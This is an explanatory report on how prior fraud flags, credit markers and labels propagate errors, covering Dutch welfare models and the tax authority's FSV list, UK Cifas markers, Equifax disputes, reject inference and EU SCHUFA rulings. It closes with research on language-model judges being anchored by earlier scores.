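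Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations partly to a threshold that was too low. Smart Check flagged everyone above a fixed score, and positive labels were far more common in the training data than problems were among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or the investigators may have judged cases differently. The pilot shows that a correction that balanced the errors in one set of applications didn't keep them balanced in the next, but it doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the failure.

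In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve it. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it can assess applications better than staff.

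The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed the model from the start. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop using it, because the city went back to caseworkers whose own flags it had found to be biased. Amsterdam has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

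The labels used to train welfare models are harder to trace elsewhere in Europe. Lighthouse asked dozens of cities for their models, code and training data, and only Rotterdam gave it this level of access. France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse that it had never audited its risk model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, alleging that the model discriminates against people with disabilities and low incomes.

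## The Dutch tax authority's fraud list and the childcare benefits scandal

In Rotterdam, a high score led to a new investigation before anyone lost a benefit. The Dutch tax authority's national fraud list could affect people without a new investigation. Staff used the list, called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud signalling facility), from November 2013 to February 2020. It covered more than 270,000 people, many of whom were on it because of an unproven tip or a mistake on a tax return. Some later couldn't get a payment plan for their debts because another department treated a tick on the list as proof of fraud.

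The tax authority also paid out childcare benefits, and its pursuit of benefit fraud became a national scandal. Officials made thousands of parents repay large sums, often over small mistakes, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. FSV was only one part of this. The accountancy firm PwC, which the tax authority hired to study the list's effects, identified the benefits office's inconsistent handling of suspicions as the root cause.

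### Who ended up on the list

According to *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the database held 542,284 entries on 244,273 people and about 30,000 business owners. Some entries recorded proven fraud. Others came from anonymous tips, police reports, or automated rules that picked out unusual tax returns.

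Staff also used the fraud list to record requests for information from other agencies. If a municipality asked about someone's income to check a welfare claim, staff could add that request to the list, because they believed that the people named in such requests often deserved a closer look. The list included an estimated 1,500 victims of fraud.

The evidence needed for an entry varied by department. The benefits office recorded only the messages it thought worth investigating, about 10% of those it received. The small-business office recorded practically every tip from outside. One employee said that when somebody wrote in about a neighbour's big car, staff doubted the story nine times out of ten but still entered it.

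The income tax and small-business offices generally didn't record what an investigation found, so a person they had cleared still looked suspicious. Staff could hide entries but not delete them. They did so about 4,000 times, mostly for entries made by mistake. The oldest entries dated from 2000. About 100,000 came from earlier systems, and nobody kept a traceable record of their origin during the transfer.

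More than 5,000 employees had access to the list until May 2019. Those with the fewest access rights, such as counter staff, could see whether a person was on the list but not why. The people on it usually didn't know they were, even when an entry led the tax authority to question them.

When an employee added an entry, the software showed how many the person already had because, according to an internal assessment, one tip meant nothing but two could justify an investigation. That is reasonable if the tips are independent. But if a neighbour complains to both the municipality and the tax authority, and the municipality then requests the person's income details, the list can contain two entries based on one neighbour's suspicion. The benefits office also consulted FSV when deciding whether to record a new tip, so the first entry could help produce the second.

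### From a tax deduction to a refused debt settlement

The clearest case of a weak suspicion leading to a later refusal began in the income tax office. Automated rules selected returns with unusual deductions, such as medical costs or gifts, and staff asked for proof. In about 80% of the cases they handled, staff corrected the return because the person couldn't show that the expenses were real.

Staff then uploaded these cases to FSV in bulk, with the boxes "fraud" and "1x1" ticked by default. The "1x1" box meant that a special team should handle the person's debts individually. An employee later told investigators that an incorrect return did not necessarily mean fraud, and that the office had assumed nothing would happen with the ticks.

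Debt collectors used entries on the fraud list. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) covers the 114,978 people whom the income tax office listed between 2014 and 2019. The "1x1" box was ticked for 45,442 of them, and some collectors took the tick to mean proven fraud. From a sample of 480 entries, PwC estimated that about 5,000 people asked for debt relief after an entry that had led to an investigation. Around 3,900 people with the tick were refused debt relief, although nobody had found intent or gross negligence.

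The tick could also affect debts that didn't exist when staff made the entry. About 4,800 people with a "1x1" mark were refused relief for a debt from a later year. Another 100 or so couldn't get a payment plan for a benefits debt, even though it was the income tax office that had listed them.

PwC acknowledged that collectors may have had other reasons for refusing, but thought 3,900 refusals out of 5,000 requests were too many to be a coincidence. A comparison with similar debtors who had no tick would have been stronger evidence, since debt relief is often refused anyway.

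### Cleared, but still on the watch list

PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) covers a smaller group, the 9,084 people the benefits office listed between 2014 and 2019. PwC examined 450 of their files and used them to estimate what happened to the rest.

The benefits office concluded that about 1,200 of these people had received the right amount and about 5,800 had not. Its conclusion about the other 2,100 is unknown. As in Rotterdam, a finding that someone had received too much could reflect either a mistake or fraud.

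After an entry, the office could put the person on a separate watch list. An employee then checked every new application or change instead of letting the computer process it. About 4,300 people were on the watch list, for an average of 4.8 years. For 308 of them, at least one check took more than a year. About 400 of the 1,200 people the office cleared stayed on the watch list afterward.

In about 250 cases, the office stopped a benefit on the day it recorded the suspicion in FSV, with no sign of an earlier investigation. About 2,300 people sent in evidence, and roughly 500 of them never got a reply. The office removed the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people.

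### The risk model for benefits

The benefits office also used a self-learning risk model to decide which cases to check first. Like Rotterdam's, this kind of model can pick up mistakes from the earlier decisions it learns from.

FSV may have contributed to this at the start. The finance ministry told parliament that the tax authority used the list in 2013 when it first filled the risk model with data. PwC, whose study covered 2014 onward, found no sign that FSV supplied the model with data. Both accounts can be correct, since a model can keep patterns from its first data after the supply stops. It is unclear whether the 2013 entries served as labels or as information about applicants, or how long they influenced the scores.

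The model's use of nationality is better documented. The tax authority used dual nationality to classify risk automatically, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The data protection authority found this unnecessary and unlawful. In May 2018, the tax authority's systems still recorded 1.4 million people as dual nationals. The resulting fine was €2.75 million, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

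### How the intent label blocked payment plans

Parents could end up with large debts if the tax authority later decided they had received too much childcare benefit. Anyone could normally repay over 24 months. People who couldn't afford that could ask for a personal payment plan based on their means, or for a debt settlement with all their creditors. The tax authority could refuse both if it decided that the debt was due to *intent or gross negligence*.

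Suppose a parent owes €24,000 and can spare €100 a month. Under a personal plan, she pays €2,400 over two years. The authority then stops pursuing the remaining €21,600, although it can deduct money from her benefits for another three years. Without the plan, she has to pay €1,000 a month. If she misses payments and the authority decides she is to blame, she has to pay the whole remaining debt at once.

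Collectors were supposed to ask the benefits office's investigators whether a person was to blame. One criterion was whether the person had answered earlier requests for information. This test was risky because the office had not responded to evidence people submitted, and PwC found people who said they had sent documents that the office had no record of.

Collectors sometimes skipped the question when they were busy and looked in FSV for the "1x1" tick instead. The tick appeared on 57% of entries in childcare cases and 21% in housing benefit cases. Staff also treated two legal tests as one, although the tests had separate criteria. The first was whether a person had wrongly claimed a benefit through intent or gross negligence, which could justify a fine. The second was whether the person was to blame for letting the debt arise.

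PwC's study doesn't show how often the label was justified, because PwC didn't judge whether the suspicions were correct. It found that about 1,000 people had the label that blocked payment plans without any case report to support it. A missing report doesn't prove that a label was wrong, but many of the reports that did exist softened the original finding in the person's favour, which is a reason to doubt the labels without reports. The files with reports may have differed from the others, so their results may not apply to the rest.

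### What the list caused

In a June 2023 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister divided the people on the list into three groups (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023). The tax authority accepted that the list had affected 17,337 of them. Another 113,298 had faced measures such as a corrected tax return or a refused payment plan, which the authority attributed to other causes. It found no consequences for the remaining 136,598.

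| Consequence | People affected | Link to FSV |
|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring for too long | 5,703, plus 4,870 with sensitive data in their entry | Accepted by the tax authority |
| Refusal of a payment plan or debt cancellation | 3,837 | Accepted by the tax authority |
| Refusal of a debt settlement | 300 (interim figure) | Accepted by the tax authority |
| Benefit reduced or stopped | 3,263 | Counted because no case report explained the decision |
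| Harm after the tax authority emailed data to other bodies | 0 | Recipients reported no consequences |

These figures confirm that the list led to refusals, but they also support PwC's caution about the cause. The tax authority found 32,819 people on the list whose request for a payment plan or debt cancellation it had refused for other reasons. In PwC's benefits study, about half of the roughly 1,000 people who had the tick and a refusal were listed because of an "information request", a category that included requests for debt relief. Some of them may have been put on the list only because they had already asked for help.

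The authority's claim that FSV had not caused the later corrections to the returns of 96,458 people is more debatable. It may be correct in that the returns contained mistakes, but an FSV entry could be a reason to have an employee check a return that the computer would otherwise have processed. If two people make the same mistake and only the one on the list is checked, the correction is accurate, but the list still affected who had to pay.

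Stigma is harder to measure, and nobody has counted how many decisions it influenced. The data protection authority thought it plausible that employees saw everyone in FSV as a possible fraudster, especially employees who could see only that a name was on the list.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million for six violations (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). The fine included €1 million for having no legal basis for the list (FSV) and €750,000 for keeping wrong and outdated information. The minister accepted the findings. The tax authority had itself concluded in January 2019 that FSV broke privacy law, but kept it running for another 13 months, until journalists began asking about it.

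The decision also describes discrimination in how the tax authority looked for fraud. Some internal documents listed foreign nationality as a reason to select people for further checks. Others listed gifts to mosques, or high medicine costs claimed by people whose surnames ended in "-ić", as warning signs. As with police patrols, extra checks on some groups could make those groups look more prone to fraud in the records.

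### Repair after a list has been shared

To undo a wrong entry, the tax authority had to find every decision that relied on it, but FSV didn't log who viewed, changed or exported an entry. PwC had to piece together each benefits file from about ten systems.

The list had also spread beyond its own database. Employees could export entries to Excel or Word, and PwC found more than 25 local copies on a shared drive that the benefits office said it had cleaned. The income tax office had kept the spreadsheets it used for bulk uploads, which contained much of the list. Three models for spotting risky VAT returns used a person's presence in FSV as a warning sign. Correcting the main database would not have corrected the copies or the models.

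Investigators also found about 300 emails that gave other organisations details from or about FSV, covering 510 people. The recipients told the tax authority that they could not identify any consequences and confirmed that they had deleted the information. However, they were checking their own conduct, and an employee may have acted on a warning without recording its source.

The junior minister admitted that he saw no way to find out what staff had shared by phone. In June 2023, the tax authority opened a contact point for people who suspected that another public body had used their entry on the list against them, and 133 people came forward in the first 12 days. The authority began developing a form that they could use to ask other bodies what information those bodies held, which left much of the searching to the people the list might have harmed.

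Deleting everything at once would have made the search even harder. On the day it switched FSV off, the tax authority erased the 52% of entries that dated from before 2014, but it had a backup, which the data protection authority later used in its investigation. It is safer to block access first, keep a copy that only the repair team can use, trace the decisions, and then delete the data.

UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, faced the same conflict in October 2023. It had used cookies to collect IP addresses and other data from visitors to its websites, then unlawfully fed the data into a fraud algorithm. NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* reports that UWV reopened 460 closed cases in which it had fined people, stopped their benefits or demanded repayment, to check whether the algorithm had played a decisive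 role. UWV was willing to delete the data but needed some of it for the review.

Unlawful evidence doesn't mean that all 460 people were innocent. Some cases may have had enough other evidence to stand, while others may have depended entirely on the algorithm. It is unclear how many of the decisions UWV changed. The responsible minister refused to publish the algorithm's selection criteria, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the review.

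### Compensation

The tax authority decided to compensate people only if it could show that FSV had harmed them, or if certain factors, such as sensitive data in their entry, made harm likely. People it had monitored for too long would get €375, or €750 if their entry contained medical, criminal or other sensitive data. The junior minister based the €375 on court awards for similar harm, which were usually between €250 and €500. People would get an apology but no money if the authority found no link to actual harm.

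This rule avoids paying people whom the list never affected. But gaps in the tax authority's own records can count against the people on the list, because they have no evidence of a search or phone call that was never logged. The authority was fairer to the 3,263 people whose benefits it had cut without a case report, and counted the missing explanation in their favour.

People who had lost a payment plan had to wait longer. In June 2023, more than three years after the list closed, the government was still working out their compensation and said payment would have to wait for new legislation. Parents affected by the childcare scandal have a separate scheme, which pays recognised victims at least €30,000 but has repeatedly fallen behind schedule.

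In March 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) was still supervising the tax authority more closely than usual. That month it sent the junior finance minister *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a reassessment of how the tax authority organises its privacy work.

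## Credit files, fraud markers and rejected loan applicants

The Dutch tax authority meant its fraud list for its own staff, but banks share their suspicions on purpose. A British bank that thinks a customer has committed fraud can warn hundreds of other firms. In the United States, a missed payment that one lender reports can reach every lender that buys the borrower's credit file. Lenders also carry forward their own past refusals, because a rejected applicant can't show that they would have repaid the loan.

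### How a bank files a fraud marker

Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation, runs the UK's National Fraud Database for nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms companies. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record. They filed over 220,000 in the first half of 2026, 59% of them identity fraud, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). The database also lists victims of identity fraud, so that members take extra care with applications in the victims' names.

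Members file fraud cases with Cifas, which doesn't itself decide who committed fraud. The resulting entry is usually called a marker. Cifas's *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for filing. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". The conduct must fit one of Cifas's case types, and the member must normally have rejected the application or closed the account because of the fraud. If a case meets the standard, the member must report everyone involved. Members that don't contribute cases can't search other members' cases.

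A marker can last six years. Cifas members search the database when someone applies for an account, a loan or a job, and they also use it to monitor existing customers. A member that finds a marker must investigate further rather than simply reject the application. *Information for Consumers*, published by Cifas, describes the purpose of this investigation as confirming that the personal data on the new application is correct, so a bank can investigate thoroughly without checking whether the first bank was right.

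The notice that Cifas members give applicants warns that a record of fraud risk may lead other organisations to refuse them services, credit or employment, and that some members make these decisions automatically. Cifas also issues separate intelligence reports that alert members to possible fraud, but members must not use the information in those reports as the reason for a refusal.

People often learn about a marker only when something goes wrong. Applicants receive the general notice, and anyone can request a free copy of their record, but a bank doesn't have to tell a customer that it has filed a marker. The UK government has no plans to make banks do so, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *CIFAS* page.

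### Wrong markers before the ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms in the UK. It hears from thousands of people unhappy about a marker, and it can order a bank to remove one. Its published decisions hide customers' names but explain the evidence in detail.

In July 2024, a man identified as Mr G applied to Santander for a loan. His name and several other details matched information from fraudulent applications at other firms. Santander refused the loan and filed a marker for "false identity fraud", meaning that the applicant had invented an identity or misused someone else's. But Mr G had applied in his own name, as Santander later appeared to accept. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, the ombudsman concluded that Santander seemed to have relied solely on information from third parties, without fully investigating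 his application. Santander had to remove the marker, which had caused difficulty with Mr G's remortgage, and pay him £200.

The matches were a good reason to look more closely. The other firms may even have been right about the fraud if a criminal had been using Mr G's details, but Mr G would then have been a victim. But a third bank would have seen what looked like a new finding by Santander, when Santander had only passed on what other firms had reported.

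Another customer, Mr L, found out in late 2023 that three firms had placed markers against his name, after a bank he had used for more than seven years told him it was closing his accounts. One of the three, Lloyds, had used SIRA, a different fraud database. Because of the Lloyds markers, yet another bank froze the account that received his salary. All the firms eventually accepted that none of the markers should have been there, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4983928*. It is unclear whether the firms had relied on one another or made separate mistakes.

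Removing the markers didn't immediately undo what other firms had done. The bank that froze Mr L's account had promised to release it once Lloyds removed its markers. Lloyds did so by 8 August 2024, but the account was still frozen when the ombudsman made the final decision. Lloyds also kept an internal note that it suspected Mr L of giving it inaccurate information.

When several firms make the same mistake, it can be hard to decide who should pay. The ombudsman thought £1,000 would probably have been fair if one firm had been responsible for Mr L's troubles. The other two firms had paid £150 each, and Lloyds had to add £500. A customer of Cynergy Bank got no compensation, although Cynergy admitted filing a marker by mistake and removed it after two months. Another firm's marker was on his record throughout, so the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264* treats Cynergy's marker as having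 had no effect. That is logical for one firm, but if both markers were wrong, each firm could use the other's mistake as an excuse.

### How much evidence is enough

A correct fraud report doesn't always justify a marker. In 2024, Monzo received four reports about money paid into a teenager's account, mostly from people who had bought football tickets that didn't exist. The boy had let a stranger use his account, supposedly to invest in cryptocurrency. Monzo believed he had sold access to it. The ombudsman found no evidence that he had been paid, and decided that suspecting he knew about the fraud was not enough to justify the marker (Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5890520*). The marker would have expired after two years because of his age, but he wanted to study finance and feared it would affect his career.

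Banks don't have to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, though. In the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5854936*, Audi's finance company had filed a marker after receiving a car loan application with genuine identity documents but falsified pay and bank balances. The named applicant blamed a third party. He only found out about the marker when he applied for a bank account in March 2025, and complained that he could have provided emails and CCTV footage if he had known sooner. The ombudsman found it most likely that he had made the application himself, and let the marker stand.

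A woman who had applied to HSBC for a mortgage also lost her case. Somebody had altered the bank statements in her application, and she said her broker did it. The ombudsman considered whether HSBC had been entitled to file the marker in 2023 and whether the evidence still justified it in 2026. She had lost most of her messages with the broker when she changed phones. There were other reasons to doubt her account, including conflicting information about her employer and salary, so the result seems reasonable.

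The test for removing a marker was demanding, however. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6166928*, the ombudsman accepted that the complainant might be telling the truth, but could not find that there were "no grounds for reasonable suspicion" that she had taken part. In the Monzo case, suspicion of the teenager's involvement had not been enough to keep a marker. The two cases had different facts, but the Monzo test is much more favourable to a person trying to clear their name.

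A mistaken fraud marker can stay on file for a long time, even when the bank admits the mistake. Zopa, an online bank, wrongly filed a marker in January 2023, and the customer lost a job opportunity in March. He didn't ask Zopa to remove the marker until May 2025, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5887579* cites this delay as a reason for approving compensation of only £250. A mistaken TSB marker stayed on file for about a year, and during that time another bank refused the customer an account. TSB offered him £1,000, more than the ombudsman might have ordered (Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5765382*).

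These cases don't show how often markers are wrong, because only some complaints reach a published decision. The database also misses many people it should contain. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, reviewed how firms deal with money mules, who move the proceeds of crime for others. It found that firms had reported only 37% of the mules they had removed as customers (Macfarlanes' *FCA finds that firms are falling short in their efforts*). Firms told the regulator that the standard of proof was hard to meet (GRIP's *FCA wants firms to do more to disrupt money mule activity*).

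A lower standard would catch more money mules, but it would also put markers on more people like the Monzo teenager. Abolishing markers would do harm too, by allowing more fraud. Cifas credits its data sharing and other services with preventing £2.4 billion of fraud losses in 2025. Requiring the second bank to look at the first bank's evidence before refusing someone would do less harm, and members must already be able to retrieve that evidence.

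### How a credit bureau investigates a dispute

A credit bureau collects records of people's debts and payments, then sells reports and scores based on them to lenders, landlords and employers. The companies that supply the records, such as banks and debt collectors, are called furnishers. In the United States, anyone can dispute an entry, and the bureau must then carry out a reasonable investigation, normally within 30 days.

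In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ordered Equifax to change how it handles disputes, of which it processes about 765,000 a month. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. Fortune's *CFPB fines Equifax for credit reporting problems* puts the penalty at $15 million.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax handled a typical dispute. A consumer explained what was wrong and could attach documents, such as a letter from the lender. Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short note. People who disputed an entry online could choose from fewer than a quarter of the codes. Equifax then sent the dispute to the furnisher through e-OSCAR, a system it owns with three other credit reporting agencies. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code meaning that the entry was accurate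 or that Equifax should change or delete it.

In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the response of the furnisher, the company that had supplied the disputed information, without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it. Its staff never looked at most documents submitted online, which broke the company's own policy. Chi Chi Wu, a consumer lawyer, calls this deference to furnishers "parroting" in WTOP's *Equifax ordered to pay $15 million* (2025).

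Asking the furnisher makes sense because it knows more about the debt than the bureau does. But the furnisher may check the disputed entry against the same record that produced it. Suppose consumers dispute 1,000 entries and 300 are wrong. Of those errors, 240 are in the furnisher's own database, perhaps because a clerk credited a payment to the wrong customer. The other 60 were introduced when the data was sent to the bureau.

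If the lender only compares each entry with its database, it will correct the 60 and confirm the other 940, of which 240 (26%) are still wrong, compared with 30% before anyone checked. If staff instead checked the original payment records and found four out of five mistakes, only 60 of the remaining 760 entries (8%) would be wrong. In both cases, the consumer would be told that the lender had verified the entry.

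Bankruptcy records had a similar problem. Until February 2023, Equifax generally sent disputes about them to the company that supplied its public records, without the consumer's documents. The supplier searched its automated system, and Equifax accepted the result. Equifax's policies didn't call for staff to check PACER, a cheap online database of federal court records, even when a consumer had sent evidence that the supplier was wrong.

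Disputing an entry repeatedly could make it harder to get corrected. If someone sent more than two disputes about an entry within 90 days, Equifax presumed the later ones frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no good way to tell whether the person was repeating a baseless complaint or Equifax had failed to fix a real mistake.

Earlier that month, the CFPB had sued another bureau, Experian, alleging that it ran "sham investigations" of disputes (National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Paying $15 Million For Consumer Dispute Failures*).

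### Deleted errors that came back

Some people won a dispute and later found the same error back on their file. US law lets a bureau restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer within five business days. The CFPB found that Equifax often restored entries without getting the certification or telling the consumer, partly because it failed to recognise entries it had already deleted.

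Equifax usually "suppressed" a deleted entry, hiding it from credit reports but keeping a trace so that its software could block the entry if a furnisher sent it again. Sometimes Equifax erased the entry completely, so the software had nothing to compare a new submission with and could not block it.

Suppression didn't always work either, because it generally blocked only near-exact matches. If a hospital reported a debt that a patient had already paid, the patient could get it deleted. But if the hospital then sold the debt to a collection company, which reported it under its own name and account number, Equifax's software could treat it as a new debt. Some furnishers could also overwrite corrected information when they sent their records in bulk.

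Equifax had no dispute code for an entry that had returned. If the patient complained again, Equifax handled the complaint as a first dispute and didn't tell the furnisher that the patient had already won.

A coding error in March 2022 also duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 files, so one contested debt could look like two. Equifax fixed the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November. A separate error, which lasted three weeks that spring, made the credit scores of more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low. This error was new rather than inherited, but lenders who bought the scores may have offered worse terms because of them.

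The order requires Equifax to evaluate furnishers' answers and investigate illogical ones. Equifax must also keep a single record of each dispute for three years and try to recognise a deleted debt even when a different furnisher reports it. To find careless furnishers, it has to track how often each one gives illogical answers, attracts repeat disputes and confirms its own entries. A high confirmation rate is hard to interpret on its own, since a furnisher with excellent records and one that never checks anything will both confirm nearly everything. Examining a random sample of confirmed entries would help tell them apart.

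### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A person can dispute what is in a credit file, but a refused applicant has no repayment record with the lender. This is the selective labels problem that D'Amour encountered with very small loans. Lenders still want models that work for everyone who applies, so they often use *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved.

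The crudest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600 and refuses 400, including most of the people with no credit history. If it had approved everyone, the results would have been:

| | No credit history | Credit history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Refused | 250 | 150 | 400 |
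| Refused, but would have defaulted | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The lender can't see the last row. Its estimate of the default rate depends on what it assumes about the people it refused:

| Estimated default rate | No credit history | Credit history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Every refused applicant labeled a defaulter | 85% | 25% | 43% |
| True rate | 12% | 11% | 11% |

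The two groups are almost equally risky. In the data on approved loans, people without a credit history look twice as risky as the others. The crude method makes them look very likely to default, but its 85% figure mainly reflects how many of them the lender refused.

As with the courier company's risk engine, testing a model on these labels would hide the problem. A model that repeated the lender's old decisions would match 97% of the labels but be right about only 65% of the applicants.

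More careful methods use approved applicants to stand in for similar people who were refused. In the example, the lender could apply the 10% default rate to all 300 people without a credit history and the 4.5% rate to the other 700. This gives an overall rate of about 6%, still well below the true 11%. The method fails because refused applicants with a credit history were much riskier than approved ones, perhaps because loan officers noticed something the data didn't record. In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) argued that reject inference can't reliably improve a model without extra information or assumptions about refused applicants.

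How much it matters that a credit model is trained only on approved applicants depends on how selective the lender is. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) tested this in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, using data from a lender that had approved nearly everyone, including people it would normally refuse. A model trained only on applicants who met the lender's usual cutoff was almost as accurate as one trained on all applicants. But when they trained and tested models on only the safest applicants, as a very strict lender would, the tests overestimated how well the models would work for all applicants, sometimes by a large amount.

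Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) made an even more direct comparison in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. Kreditech, a German online lender, had given small loans to 1,967 applicants without using a score to select them. About 66% of them defaulted, compared with 39% of the customers it had approved in the normal way. Data from the normal loans alone would have led to a serious underestimate of the risk of lending to the public. Still, labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter made the model worse than ignoring those applicants.

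### The cost of lending to find out

Kreditech's results also support lenders' argument that lending to everyone is too expensive. Its normal selection process prevented many bad loans, though the lender could not tell from it how many good loans it had also prevented. Borrowers who default can also face debt collectors and a damaged credit file.

Suppose the lender in the invented example earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £600 on each default. Lending to all 400 refused applicants would earn £32,000 and lose £48,000, for a net loss of £16,000. The 150 applicants with a credit history would account for a £20,000 loss, but the 250 without one would bring in a £4,000 profit, which the lender misses by refusing them.

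A lender could approve a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse, at an average cost of £1,600. Forty loans would be too few to show whether lending to this group is profitable, because a 12% default rate is close to the 14% at which the lender would break even. The lender would need to repeat the test for many months. It could reduce the cost by making the test loans smaller or by excluding the riskiest applicants, but it would learn nothing about anyone it excluded.

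Another option is to check whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere. This costs less, but it leaves out people every lender refused, and the other loan may have had a different interest rate. If all the lenders bought the same mistaken credit report, the people it harmed most would be the most likely to be missing.

### When a score becomes a decision

A credit bureau can say that it only calculates a score and the bank decides, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores worked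 but kept the details secret.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it didn't make such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have.

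The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, and the GDPR still allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. It is unclear how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that gives the score real but limited weight might fall outside the ruling, even if a wrong entry in the credit file changes the outcome.

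UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, so its relevance to Cifas markers is limited. Bank staff may also have judged the case before filing a marker, which makes it harder to call the marker an automated decision.

On the same day, the court ruled in two related cases, C-26/22 and C-64/22, on how long a bureau may keep information. Germany's public insolvency register deleted the record of a person's discharge from remaining debts after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. The court held that a private bureau can't keep such data for longer than the public register does. The information was accurate, but keeping it longer undermined the fresh start the law had given people.

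In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what people can demand to know about a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the bureau had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The bureau could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

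## Language models that are shown an earlier verdict

Researchers can measure how much an earlier verdict influences a language model by giving it the same case with and without the verdict and comparing its answers. It is harder to measure how much a credit score influences a bank, because nobody can make the bank decide the same application again without having seen the score. Experiments published in 2026 found that most of the models tested moved towards the earlier verdict, even when it was wrong. But similar past cases can also help a model decide correctly, so hiding every past decision can lead to mistakes too.

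### The same text scored twice

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text, but the models were not told this.

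Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier verdict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 when it was shown no earlier score. When it was shown one, its new score almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. On one of the summaries, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score.

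In the experiment, the earlier score always came with an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the drop by itself. Every earlier score was also a fail, so it is unclear whether an earlier pass would make these models too lenient.

A model can reasonably take an earlier score into account, since in ordinary use a low score is some evidence that a text is bad. But a system that treats the new score as an independent check counts the earlier score twice, as it would if a flag had been copied.

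### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The researchers, who work for the communications company Infobip, also tested 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each sample as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had misclassified 222 of them.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those 222 samples (21.6%) when it judged them without seeing the old labels, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included the old, wrong label.

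The researchers put a wrong label in the prompt for each of the 219 samples that the older model had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly when shown no label. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10.2%).

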